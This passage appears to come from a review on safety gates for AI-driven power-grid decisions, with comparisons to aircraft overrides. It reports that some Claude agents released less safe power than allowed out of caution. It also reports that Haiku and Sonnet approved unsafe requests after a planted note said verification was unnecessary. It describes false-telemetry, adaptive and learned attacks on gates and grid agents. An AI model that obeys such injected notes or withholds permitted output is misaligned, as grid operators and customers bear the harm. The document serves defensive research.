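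A check that raised an alarm when the meter and the estimate disagreed still approved 58% of the unsafe requests. Near the limit, a false reading can change the decision even when it differs from the estimate by no more than ordinary meter error. Suppose the estimate is 1.033 and the meter reads 1.036. The gap of 0.003 is within the meter's typical error, so there is no alarm. But a rise of 0.015 would bring the estimate to 1.048 and the reading to 1.051, which are on opposite sides of the limit.

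Xia's gate checks four meters, choosing the places where it predicts the largest rise in voltage. If it instead chose the places with the highest estimated voltage, an attacker could lower the estimate there and steer the gate towards other meters. When the gate chose that way, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%.

Finally, the gate tests its prediction by releasing a quarter or half of the requested power and measuring the voltage again. If the voltage rises too much, the gate rejects the rest. This trial is meant to catch errors in the network model. It doesn't catch an attack that only falsifies telemetry, because the solar units respond as predicted and only the reported starting voltage is wrong.

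The table shows the share of unsafe requests each gate approved under three kinds of corruption, and the share of safe requests it rejected when all data were correct. A wrong phase label means the records list a unit on the wrong wire.

| Gate | False telemetry | Wrong phase labels | Wrong line data | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 24% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate, 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 0% | 51% |
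| New readings from the solar units | 94% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Smart meters compared with estimate | 58% | 40% | 24% | 4% |
| Smart-meter reading plus predicted rise | 3.2% | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Trial step only | 94% | 21% | 23% | 3% |
| Smart-meter reading plus rise, then trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 10% | 22% |

Under attack, the complete gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, but none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The test included only 147 unsafe requests with false telemetry, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%.

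The gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, mostly because of meter error. If the true voltage is 1.034 and the predicted rise is 0.015, the request is safe at 1.049. But if the meter reads 0.002 too high, the predicted voltage becomes 1.051, which is over the limit. The check against the meters rejected 56% of the safe requests that would have brought the voltage within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those that would have left it 0.75% to 1% below. A utility could apply this check only to requests that come close to the limit, and pass the rejected ones to an operator.

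Whether the new gate is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a needless rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and an unsafe approval as 99. Compared with the ordinary gate, the new one adds 0.19 units of harm for each safe request and prevents about 91 for each unsafe request made during an attack. It is the better choice if there is more than one such unsafe request for every 480 safe ones near the limit.

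### Using the readings in the estimate instead

Xia compared the direct check with a gate that feeds readings from the same four smart meters into the state estimator, which is designed to combine measurements. Xia used half of the cases to tune both gates to reject 10% of safe requests and the other half to test them. The direct check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, and the gate using the state estimator's improved estimate approved 31.9%. The direct check's rate was higher than its earlier 3.2% because tuning it to reject fewer safe requests made it more lenient.

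The estimator treats the new readings as a few more measurements among many. The false solar data are reported as similarly accurate, so they still pull the estimate towards the wrong value. The four readings typically removed only 16% of the error. In the worked example, this would raise the estimate from 1.030 to 1.032, and the predicted voltage of 1.047 would still pass. Even with 16 meters, 15% of unsafe requests passed when checked against the improved estimate.

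Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced unsafe approvals to 10.4%, close enough to 8.4% that the difference could be due to chance. But this approach requires engineers to know in advance which data to distrust. The direct check is also easier to audit, because it needs only one addition and one comparison per meter.

The direct check was not always better. When the attacker controlled only the requesting company's data, the estimator that gave solar data less weight approved 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. In that case, most of the data was outside the attacker's control, and an estimator can use all of it.

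### Attackers who know the gate

The attacks described so far targeted the ordinary gate. Xia also simulated adaptive attackers, who know each gate's design and settings and which meters it will read. They still control only the solar data and do not know what the meters will show. For each request, they choose the most promising of 18 candidate attacks. Xia fixed the method before generating 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

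While developing these attacks, Xia found a serious flaw in the new gate. The starting voltage came from an independent meter, but the predicted rise depended partly on the solar units' reported output. An attacker who controlled those reports could make the predicted rise too small. If it fell from 0.015 to 0.005, the gate would add 0.005 to the correct reading of 1.042, predict 1.047, and approve the request. The trial step also missed the problem. On the new cases, the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests, almost as high a share as the ordinary gate had approved in the main test.

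The solution was to calculate the rise from the operator's export caps, which the attacker does not control. This change barely affected predictions in normal operation. With it, the gate approved 20% of unsafe requests under adaptive attack, compared with 78% for the gate that used the four readings in its estimate and 36% for the version that gave solar data less weight.

The 20% is a better guide to security than the 3.1% from the main test, although part of the increase comes from the new cases. On those cases, even attacks aimed at the ordinary gate got 11% of unsafe requests past the new gate. Most of the violations that the adaptive attackers got through were small. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the new gate approved 1.7%, averaged over repeated meter readings.

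The remaining attacks distort the predicted rise slightly, because the digital twin still uses the false data to calculate how the network will respond. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of the attacks would change the rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did. A real attacker could also search beyond the 18 candidates, so 20% is not an upper limit. If an attacker could also falsify the smart meter readings, the gate would lose its independent evidence.

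### Wrong records and the number of meters

Errors in network records can mislead the AI and the gate even without an attacker. Most feeders carry power on three wires, called phases, and utilities don't always know which phase a customer is connected to. If the records put a solar unit on the wrong phase, the digital twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. The smart meters offer less protection against this error because their phase labels come from the same records. In such cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%. The new gate also rejected 30% of safe requests, although it's reasonable to refer these to a person when the network model is wrong.

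The trial step helps because it measures how the real network responds, but when the step is small, an error in the predicted response is hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose releasing all of the power is predicted to raise the voltage by 0.015 but would actually raise it by 0.020. If the gate releases a quarter of the power, the predicted rise is 0.00375 and the actual rise is 0.005, a discrepancy of 0.00125. A meter's constant error cancels out when the gate subtracts one reading from another. In the simulation, each reading also has a random error of about 0.001, so the difference between two readings has a typical error of 0.0014, which is larger than the discrepancy. Releasing half of the power doubles the discrepancy to 0.0025 but increases the risk that the trial itself will break the voltage limit. In the simulation, the limit was broken in 0.1% of the trials with wrong phase labels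 and in none of those with correct records.

Other errors were easier to handle. When the records gave the wrong setting for a voltage regulator, unsafe approvals fell from 14% to 0.6%. Wrong switch positions made the measurements so inconsistent that the bad-data tests caught every unsafe request. But the ordinary gate then rejected every safe request too, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

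Whether a source of data is independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong. New readings from the solar units are useless if an attacker controls the units. If only the records are wrong, the units' readings are still correct, and adding the predicted rise to them works almost as well as using the smart meters.

Checking more meters reduces unsafe approvals but causes more safe requests to be rejected. With one meter, the complete gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under the original attack and rejected 11% of safe requests. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to push the sum over the limit. More accurate meters improve both rates. When the constant meter error fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, unsafe approvals by the check without a trial step fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and false rejections fell from 36% to 9%. Reading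 smart meters on demand takes minutes, so the method suits planned changes in solar export but not emergencies.

### Claude agents with access to independent meters

The tests described so far did not need a real AI agent, because the gate treats a request the same way whoever makes it. In November 2026, Xia also gave the decision to three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent could run the state estimator and the digital twin, read up to 12 smart meters and carry out one trial step. It then approved, reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

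Xia expected the agents to make the same mistakes as the ordinary gate, because they had the same estimate and digital twin. A simple script relied on both, and it approved every unsafe request when the telemetry was false. But the agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. They detected that the readings were higher than the estimate, and they caused no violations in 174 decisions on unsafe requests.

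When the data were correct, the agents' caution led them to release only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. The script combined with the new gate released 96%.

The voluntary checks were also easy to disrupt. In one test, the request data included a note from the company stating that no verification was necessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all next to the solar units rather than where the digital twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Sonnet's mistake is a reason to let the gate choose the meters.

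When the agents' instructions included the verification rules, no agent fully approved an unsafe request under false telemetry, but violations still occurred when phase labels were wrong. In that case, the number of violations among 23 unsafe requests fell from four to one for Haiku, but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations, because rules simple enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

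When Xia applied the new gate to the decisions the agents had made without written rules, it prevented all the violations that the note had caused. Across all the tests with corrupted data, it prevented seven violations and caused none.

### Voluntary and compulsory checks

A further experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the compulsory version, it carried out an approval only if the tool had accepted the exact export caps in that approval. Both versions used the same requests and meter readings, and the cases with false telemetry included the misleading note. The table also shows a script that never used the tool.

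| | Violations in 164 unsafe cases, voluntary | Violations in 164 unsafe cases, compulsory | Safe power released, voluntary | Safe power released, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 | 12 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet | 11 | 14 | 81% | 79% |
| Script that never checks | 72 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the agents' violations, and the slight increases could be due to chance. Haiku had already used the tool voluntarily in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, so there were few unchecked decisions to prevent. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the tool had wrongly accepted, so preventing them would have required a more reliable tool. Most of these wrong acceptances were due to wrong phase labels. With such labels, 44 of the 135 settings the tool accepted after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with one of 119 after a half-size trial.

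Making the check compulsory mattered for the script, which caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, but only because the grid then blocked everything it submitted. A utility can't know in advance whether a future agent will behave like Sonnet or like the script. A compulsory check protects the grid in either case, though it reduced the Claude agents' safe solar power by 2 to 5 percentage points. These trials covered only one family of models, with about 50 cases for each condition, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

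Compulsory rules had a much clearer effect in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026). The paper's system lets a language model answer questions and propose actions for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A separate layer of software allows only approved tools, limits the number of steps, and requires an operator's approval for any action with side effects. It also takes every number shown to the operator from the underlying calculations, not from the model's text. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four models, including runs with manipulated inputs. When the researchers tested one model without the layer, the model carried out restricted actions without approval in all 45 runs that called for them.

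Software can check these rules exactly, for example by looking up whether an approval exists. Xia's checker predicts a voltage from imperfect readings and records, so it can be wrong even when every agent uses it. The layer built by Mylonas and colleagues guarantees that someone approved an action, but not that the action was safe. In their tests, a program stood in for the operator and approved every proposal, so the results do not show whether a person would have refused a bad one.

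## Warning human operators about AI advice in a grid control room

In a control room, a dispatcher decides whether to approve an AI's proposals and often has little time to do so. A gate can influence that decision instead of acting on the equipment, for example by attaching a warning to the AI's advice. The gate's value then depends on how dispatchers respond to warnings, many of which will be false.

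The best-studied case is congestion, when a line or transformer has to carry more power than it safely can, which can start a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how an AI assistant would help a dispatcher who reviews the network every five minutes and tries to spot problems a few hours ahead. The assistant recommends a remedy, such as reconnecting lines at a substation or changing the output of power stations, and shows the remedy's predicted effect and its own confidence. The dispatcher can accept the remedy, ask for an explanation, or use power-flow software to look for another one.

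### The GridOptions tool at TenneT

GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses, is one of the first AI-based tools of this kind in a real control room. It works on a slower schedule. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes it as designed for the evening before, when operators check whether the next day's forecast flows will be safe. The tool covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Opening a switch inside a substation can split it in two and send power along different routes, which avoids paying power stations to change their output.

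The tool estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations throughout the day, with everything working and after the loss of any single component. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits the longest. Then it searches for the best sequence of arrangements over the day, trading off line loading against the number and complexity of switching operations. It repeats the search with different weights on these goals to produce a range of plans. It selects 20 to 30 of them, checks them with the operators' usual power-flow software and displays them in a table. None of these steps uses a trained neural network.

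In the first deployment, most of this search runs offline. Each day, operators choose from a fixed shortlist of plans, which the developers update about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. Viebahn and colleagues chose this arrangement because the full search was slow and because operators must understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. The fixed shortlist also happens to limit an attacker, since false forecasts cannot make the tool propose a new and dangerous plan. False forecasts could still make a bad plan on the shortlist look good, because the tool recalculates the flows from each day's forecasts.

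Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. They leave a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later paper.

The tool's table marks heavily loaded hours in yellow or red. These warnings concern the grid, and no documented function warns that the advice may be unreliable or that someone may have manipulated the data. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists what the tool still lacks, including uncertainty estimates, robustness measures, and alerts when it recommends an action that operators have not seen before. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes, so far only as a design, that the AI keep testing an adopted plan against new forecasts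 and alert the operator when the plan becomes less effective.

AINETUS, an open-source platform from the European research project AI4REALNET, is meant to include warnings about the AI. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) lists alarm functions that predict when an AI agent will fail and how uncertain its predictions are. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the system alerts the operator when limited data prevent it from working autonomously. An attack that removes data could also trigger this alert, but false data that look complete might not.

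### How an AI agent copes with false data

Engineers need to know how strongly false data affect the AI's advice to decide when a warning is justified. Tjhay and colleagues define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain performance despite disturbances, and resilience as its ability to adapt and recover from them. They tested an existing agent on a simulated 14-bus network and averaged the results over 35 runs. Each run lasted up to four weeks, or 8,064 five-minute steps.

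Three programs altered the measurements that the agent received, without changing the grid itself:

- One program imitated faulty sensors. It set randomly chosen measurements to zero or multiplied them by a random factor, and each error lasted 30 minutes on average.
- A gradient attack worked out which small changes would make the agent's best action look least attractive. It changed each measurement by at most 10%, because earlier research had found that state estimation could not detect changes up to that size.
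- A learned attack used trial and error to find the most damaging moment and type of manipulation.

The robustness measures compare each run with an undisturbed one. They include the total reward (the simulator's score for running the grid well), the time until the grid fails, and the number of actions that change. Another measure is how similar a changed action is to the original. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of switching changes in the two actions, *s* the number of identical changes and *t* the number of nearly identical ones. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the numbers of substations the actions affect, and *m* the number they have in common. Then

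*C* = ½(*s* + *t*/2)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

*V* = ½(*m*/*k*₁ + *m*/*k*₂),

similarity = (*C* + *V*)/2.

Suppose the original action moves two lines at one substation. The new action moves one of those lines in the same way and also moves a line at another substation. Then *C* is 0.5, *V* is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.625.

The gradient attack changed only 1.7 actions per 1,000 steps, or about one every two days, with an average similarity of 0.24. Total reward and time until grid failure stayed above 90% of their normal values. The learned attack changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps, or about 15 a day, with a similarity of 0.025, and both measures fell below 30% of normal.

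The number of changed actions alone is a poor measure of danger. When random errors began at 80% of steps, they changed half as many actions as the learned attack, but the agent kept about 90% or more of its performance. The learned attack presumably did more damage because it targeted particular steps.

Tjhay and colleagues intended both attacks to go unnoticed by human experts. But the learned attack could also replace measurements with zero or a very large number, which a dispatcher or a simple plausibility check might well catch. The results do not separate the damage caused by these crude changes from the damage caused by changes within the 10% limit.

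To measure resilience, they timed how long the reward took to fall to its lowest point and then to reach its next high. These times averaged 40 and 39 hours under the gradient attack. They were similar under the learned attack, at 35 and 43 hours, even though it did far more damage. The times may partly reflect ordinary variation, since any fluctuating curve has a low point with a higher one after it. The learned attack also ended many runs early, and a run that ends in grid failure cannot contribute a later recovery.

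The simulator carried out the agent's actions directly, so the experiment does not show how many bad actions a dispatcher would have refused. It also does not establish when to warn a dispatcher. Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work to agree with decision-makers on the values at which an agent counts as safe.

### Four ways to handle suspect advice

A gate that suspects a recommendation can withhold it, show it with a warning, lower its stated confidence or require a second check. Suppose the gate flags 100 recommendations, of which false data have corrupted 10. That would be a much better precision than the 0.9% in the earlier base-rate example. Suppose also that the dispatcher cannot tell good advice from bad by looking at it. With made-up values for how often the dispatcher or the check rejects advice, the results are these:

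| Response | Assumption | Corrupted advice carried out | Good advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The dispatcher never sees the advice | 0 | 90 |
| Show with a warning | The dispatcher rejects half | 5 | 45 |
| Lower the confidence | The dispatcher rejects a tenth | 9 | 9 |
| Require a second check | The check rejects 9 corrupted and 5 good recommendations | 1 | 5 |

Withholding flagged recommendations stops the bad ones among them, but the dispatcher then has to find a remedy by hand, possibly while the line is already overloaded. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name loss of skill as a risk of AI assistance, so a dispatcher who usually relies on the AI may be slow to find one. The gate also has to notify the dispatcher when it blocks a recommendation, or the dispatcher may conclude that the AI found no problem.

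A dispatcher can read a warning in seconds but must then work out what is wrong, so a warning is more useful if it identifies the suspicious measurement. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) suggests status indicators that distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour. With these, a dispatcher could respond differently to a missing sensor than to a probable attack.

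Lowering the confidence shown with the AI's advice adds no delay, but the change may be too small to notice. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time with sound data and 20% of the time with corrupted data. If the chance of corruption is 10%, the correct confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. A dispatcher may treat 83% much like 90%, and can't tell from the number alone that the drop comes from a possible attack.

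A second check does best in the table, but only because the example assumes it uses independent evidence. A three-minute check would also take more than half of the interval between two network reviews, and several recommendations flagged at once would form a queue.

The right choice therefore depends on how much time is left. In two sessions at TenneT, Koster and colleagues asked operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that time pressure rises as an event approaches, while forecasts become more certain. The evening before, there is time for a second check, and operators were willing to wait about an hour for GridOptions' results. After an unexpected line failure, they may have only minutes. In Koster and colleagues' design for that situation, the operator limits the AI's search to one region so that it finishes in under five minutes. A gate could keep a few plans that someone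 has already checked for such moments, and offer one when it blocks new advice.

### What false alarms and misses do to attention

Psychologists distinguish two responses to an alarm system, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance is the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alert means that conditions are safe.

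*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. A dispatcher who has seen many false warnings may therefore ignore the next one. The dispatcher may also lose confidence in advice that carries no warning, and rechecking that advice takes time.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* reports a study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues of where people look. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching the aircraft's systems. One group had no automatic monitor, another had one that was always right, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance, in which misses lead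 people to watch the instruments more closely themselves. In a control room, operators would have to take that attention from other tasks.

How obvious an error is may also matter, according to research cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. These experiments used laboratory tasks or simulated flight, so the effects could be larger or smaller for experienced grid dispatchers.

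The findings affect where to set the threshold for a warning. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are corrupted. A sensitive detector flags 8 of them along with 72 good ones, so 10% of its warnings are right. A stricter detector flags 5 corrupted and 5 good ones, so 50% are right. If dispatchers heed warnings about as often as past warnings have been right, the sensitive detector stops 0.8 corrupted recommendations on average and the stricter one stops 2.5. The stricter detector therefore gives better protection even though it misses more attacks. This problem, known as alarm fatigue, doesn't arise if the gate withholds the advice automatically.

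With either detector, a recommendation without a warning is very likely to be sound. The share is 99.8% with the sensitive detector and 99.5% with the stricter one. A dispatcher would hardly notice this difference from experience, although the stricter detector misses 5 corrupted recommendations instead of 2.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance of this kind as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in computer-aided decisions.

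*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people rely too little on AI more often than they rely on it too much, though this varies considerably with context. It also cites research on judges who ignored helpful AI recommendations about bail. A warning that makes dispatchers more suspicious of all advice could therefore do harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* cautions that many laboratory studies give unfamiliar tasks to paid online workers, whose behaviour is weak evidence of how experts use AI in work they know well.

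An experiment can measure how often people accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice by recording their decisions before and after they see it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this method to compare two ways of explaining an AI's alerts about attacks on drones. One of its measures, relative self-reliance, is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. If they keep it in 30 of 40 such cases, relative self-reliance is 75%. A matching measure shows how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct AI advice. A useful warning should raise relative self-reliance without making people less likely to switch to correct advice.

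*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tests AI recommendations on a mix of real and false security alerts. It counts how often an explanation changes a participant's initial judgement and measures accuracy, which is needed to tell whether the changes were improvements. In both studies, the AI helps people recognise attacks on something other than itself. A warning about grid advice would have to convince the dispatcher that the AI itself may be working from false data.

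In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three also rated the tool itself, giving it 92 for usability and 0 for workload, but two of them had been chosen because they did so well on the tasks.

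Viebahn and colleagues point out that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The test therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would notice a bad plan. Neither this study nor the two security studies tested warnings about manipulated AI advice on professional grid operators. The AI4REALNET project has much of what such an experiment would need. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists simulated cyberattacks and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust among the project's results, but gives no measurements of how operators respond to attack warnings.

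### What a dispatcher can and cannot check

The main argument for human review is that a dispatcher may have information the AI lacks. GridOptions leaves the final choice to the operator partly because new information may arrive after the tool has finished its calculations. It also shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans instead of giving a single answer. Its developers expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and needless rejection, but the test at TenneT did not measure either.

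Human review works best when an attack reaches only the AI. Suppose a line carries 96% of its limit, but an attacker changes the AI's input to 105%, and the AI recommends splitting a substation. The dispatcher's screen still shows 96%, so the dispatcher can see that the line isn't overloaded and reject the recommendation. Tjhay and colleagues simulated attacks like this, which altered the AI's input but not the grid. A dispatcher with separate, correct data might have prevented some of the damage.

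If the attacker falsifies the data before they reach both the AI and the control room, the dispatcher's screen also shows 105%. Like the ordinary gate in the solar-power study, the dispatcher then relies on the same false data as the AI, and a power-flow simulation would only confirm the remedy. More experience or a better explanation may not help, because the explanation will match everything on the screen.

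Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case in *SoK*. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure.

Human review also cannot help when false data keeps the AI from making a needed recommendation. If the line carries 105% of its limit but the false reading is 95%, the AI detects no overload and recommends nothing. The dispatcher has no proposal to question, and a gate that only examines proposals has nothing to attach a warning to. The detector would have to check the incoming data continuously, whether or not the AI has made a recommendation.

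Operators may be able to get some independent evidence by telephone. They already give switching instructions that way, so they could ask someone at the substation to read a local instrument. This takes minutes and requires staff on site, so it is more practical for the next day's plan than for an overload in progress.

A grid operator may also drop the review step once a tool seems to work. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, first used its Optimizer to advise staff on control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. The project team aimed to maximize the tool's usage rate and later made the tool fully automated. A high usage rate is weak evidence that review is safe to remove, because the rate rises whenever staff accept advice, whether or not the advice is right.

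## Automatic safety overrides in aircraft and a chemical plant

Swissgrid automated a tool that had been advising its staff. Engineers have automated some safety decisions in aircraft and chemical plants for another reason: a person may be unconscious or too slow to act. These systems have been in real use for years, so their records contain events that simulations tend to leave out.

This section covers three cases, none of which involves a recommendation from a modern AI system. The F-16 fighter has an override that corrects a human pilot, and airliners have a warning that prompts the crew to climb. The third case is a petrochemical plant attacked in 2017, where safety controllers supervised conventional equipment.

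### When the F-16 takes control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an F-16 away from the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. US Air Force jets have carried it since 2014. While the pilot flies, the software keeps predicting what would happen if it took over at that moment. It would roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g, a force of five times the pilot's normal weight.

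In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog, the NASA engineer who managed the flight tests, divides the jet's predicted recovery path into a short delay before the jet responds, the manoeuvre and the climb that follows. The software compares this path with a stored terrain map, using the highest point in each band of distance ahead to be cautious. It starts the recovery at the last moment. This resembles Sha's recovery test for the Simplex architecture, with the pilot in place of the high-performance controller.

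A simplified formula shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. If a jet dives at speed *V* and angle *γ* and pulls up at *n* times the acceleration of gravity *g*, it loses a height of roughly

*V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*).

Skoog's team measured danger by the seconds left before a recovery would come too late, not by metres, because the altitude needed to pull up varies widely. A 5 g pull-up takes about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, but about 1,150 metres from a 60-degree dive at 300 metres per second.

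### Keeping out of the pilot's way

Skoog lists three design rules in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance may switch it off.

In 1997 flight tests, pilots triggered the same recovery by hand at lower and lower heights and rated how anxious they felt. Recoveries with more than about 1.5 seconds to spare felt needlessly early, so the designers let the system act only when no more than that remained. In the 30-degree dive, the jet sinks 125 metres a second, or about 190 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system therefore has to start its recovery between 400 and 210 metres above the ground, ignoring the time the jet takes to roll and any safety margin.

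An automatic override can wait this long because it doesn't have to allow for a person's reaction time. A warning has to come earlier, when it is more likely to be unnecessary. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports broad agreement among researchers that an intervention is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". This means it should come late and maneuver the aircraft as hard as its limits permit.

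Early versions sometimes treated a canyon wall as ground ahead and kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted, so engineers narrowed the strip of map that the software searches when a pilot is deliberately flying low. This reduced needless activations but also protection. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes further changes after 2010 to the predictions, recoveries and height margins, meant to widen protection and reduce needless activations.

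### Counting the saves

Two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada, one in January 2020 and the other in July, because hard turns had drained the blood from their brains. According to the Air Force Safety Center's account in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the system took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in the first case and about 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the second. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it, but the Safety Center judged that they would have acted too late on their own.

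The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only mean that one is older.

Counting saves also depends partly on judgement, because nobody can observe a crash that didn't happen. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, a fighter with a simpler version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up himself. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have kept descending.

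The counts include only successes, not needless activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. That figure is an engineering estimate based on test flights modelled on past accidents, not an operational result.

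The event most like a gate on an AI happened in 1995, on a research F-16 with a prototype of the system. An undetected failure made an automatic bombing system roll the jet towards the ground from about 500 feet (150 metres). The prototype overrode the command, and the jet levelled out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the prototype did. Engineers later calculated that with this delay the jet would have descended another 475 feet, to 185 feet below the surface. The prototype needed only a correct position and map, and the failure had affected neither.

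### How a false position becomes a terrain warning

The F-16 system combines its terrain map with GPS data, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Airliners have a similar terrain warning system, but it tells the crew to pull up rather than taking control. In recent years, many airliners have flown through areas affected by spoofing, the transmission of false satellite-navigation signals. Spoofing differs from jamming, which drowns out the real signals.

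US regulators began requiring the original warning system on large airliners in the 1970s. It relies mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below. The system doesn't need a satellite position, but it cannot detect a mountain ahead. The modern version also locates the aircraft on a terrain map and checks its predicted path against the map. It can give up to 60 seconds' warning of steep terrain.

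Suppose an airliner is flying over the sea at 3,000 metres, and a false signal indicates that it is over mountains 3,500 metres high. The look-ahead function calculates correctly from the position it received, but that position is inside a mountain on the map, so the function commands an immediate climb.

Some false warnings occur at cruising height, where a barometric altimeter, which works from air pressure, may read 11,000 metres. Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high, so a wrong map position alone cannot explain such a warning, and the system has probably received a false altitude as well. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lists misleading satellite altitude among the effects of interference.

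### What authorities and crews have documented

EASA's bulletin, revised in July 2026, describes false "pull up" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Because the cockpit ranks terrain warnings above warnings about other aircraft, a crew that obeys a false terrain warning may climb through other traffic while traffic warnings have lower priority. Crews get no alert showing whether they are being jammed or spoofed, and the effects can appear after the aircraft has left the affected area.

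The bulletin establishes that these events happen but doesn't give their frequency, and other sources don't either. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026) relays data supplied to the BBC that show a rapid rise in spoofing across Europe, especially around the Baltic, but the data count spoofing incidents, not false terrain warnings. A workgroup of aviation specialists studied spoofing in 2024, and its summary, published by the UN aviation agency ICAO, calls the number of false alerts "astounding" but doesn't give the number.

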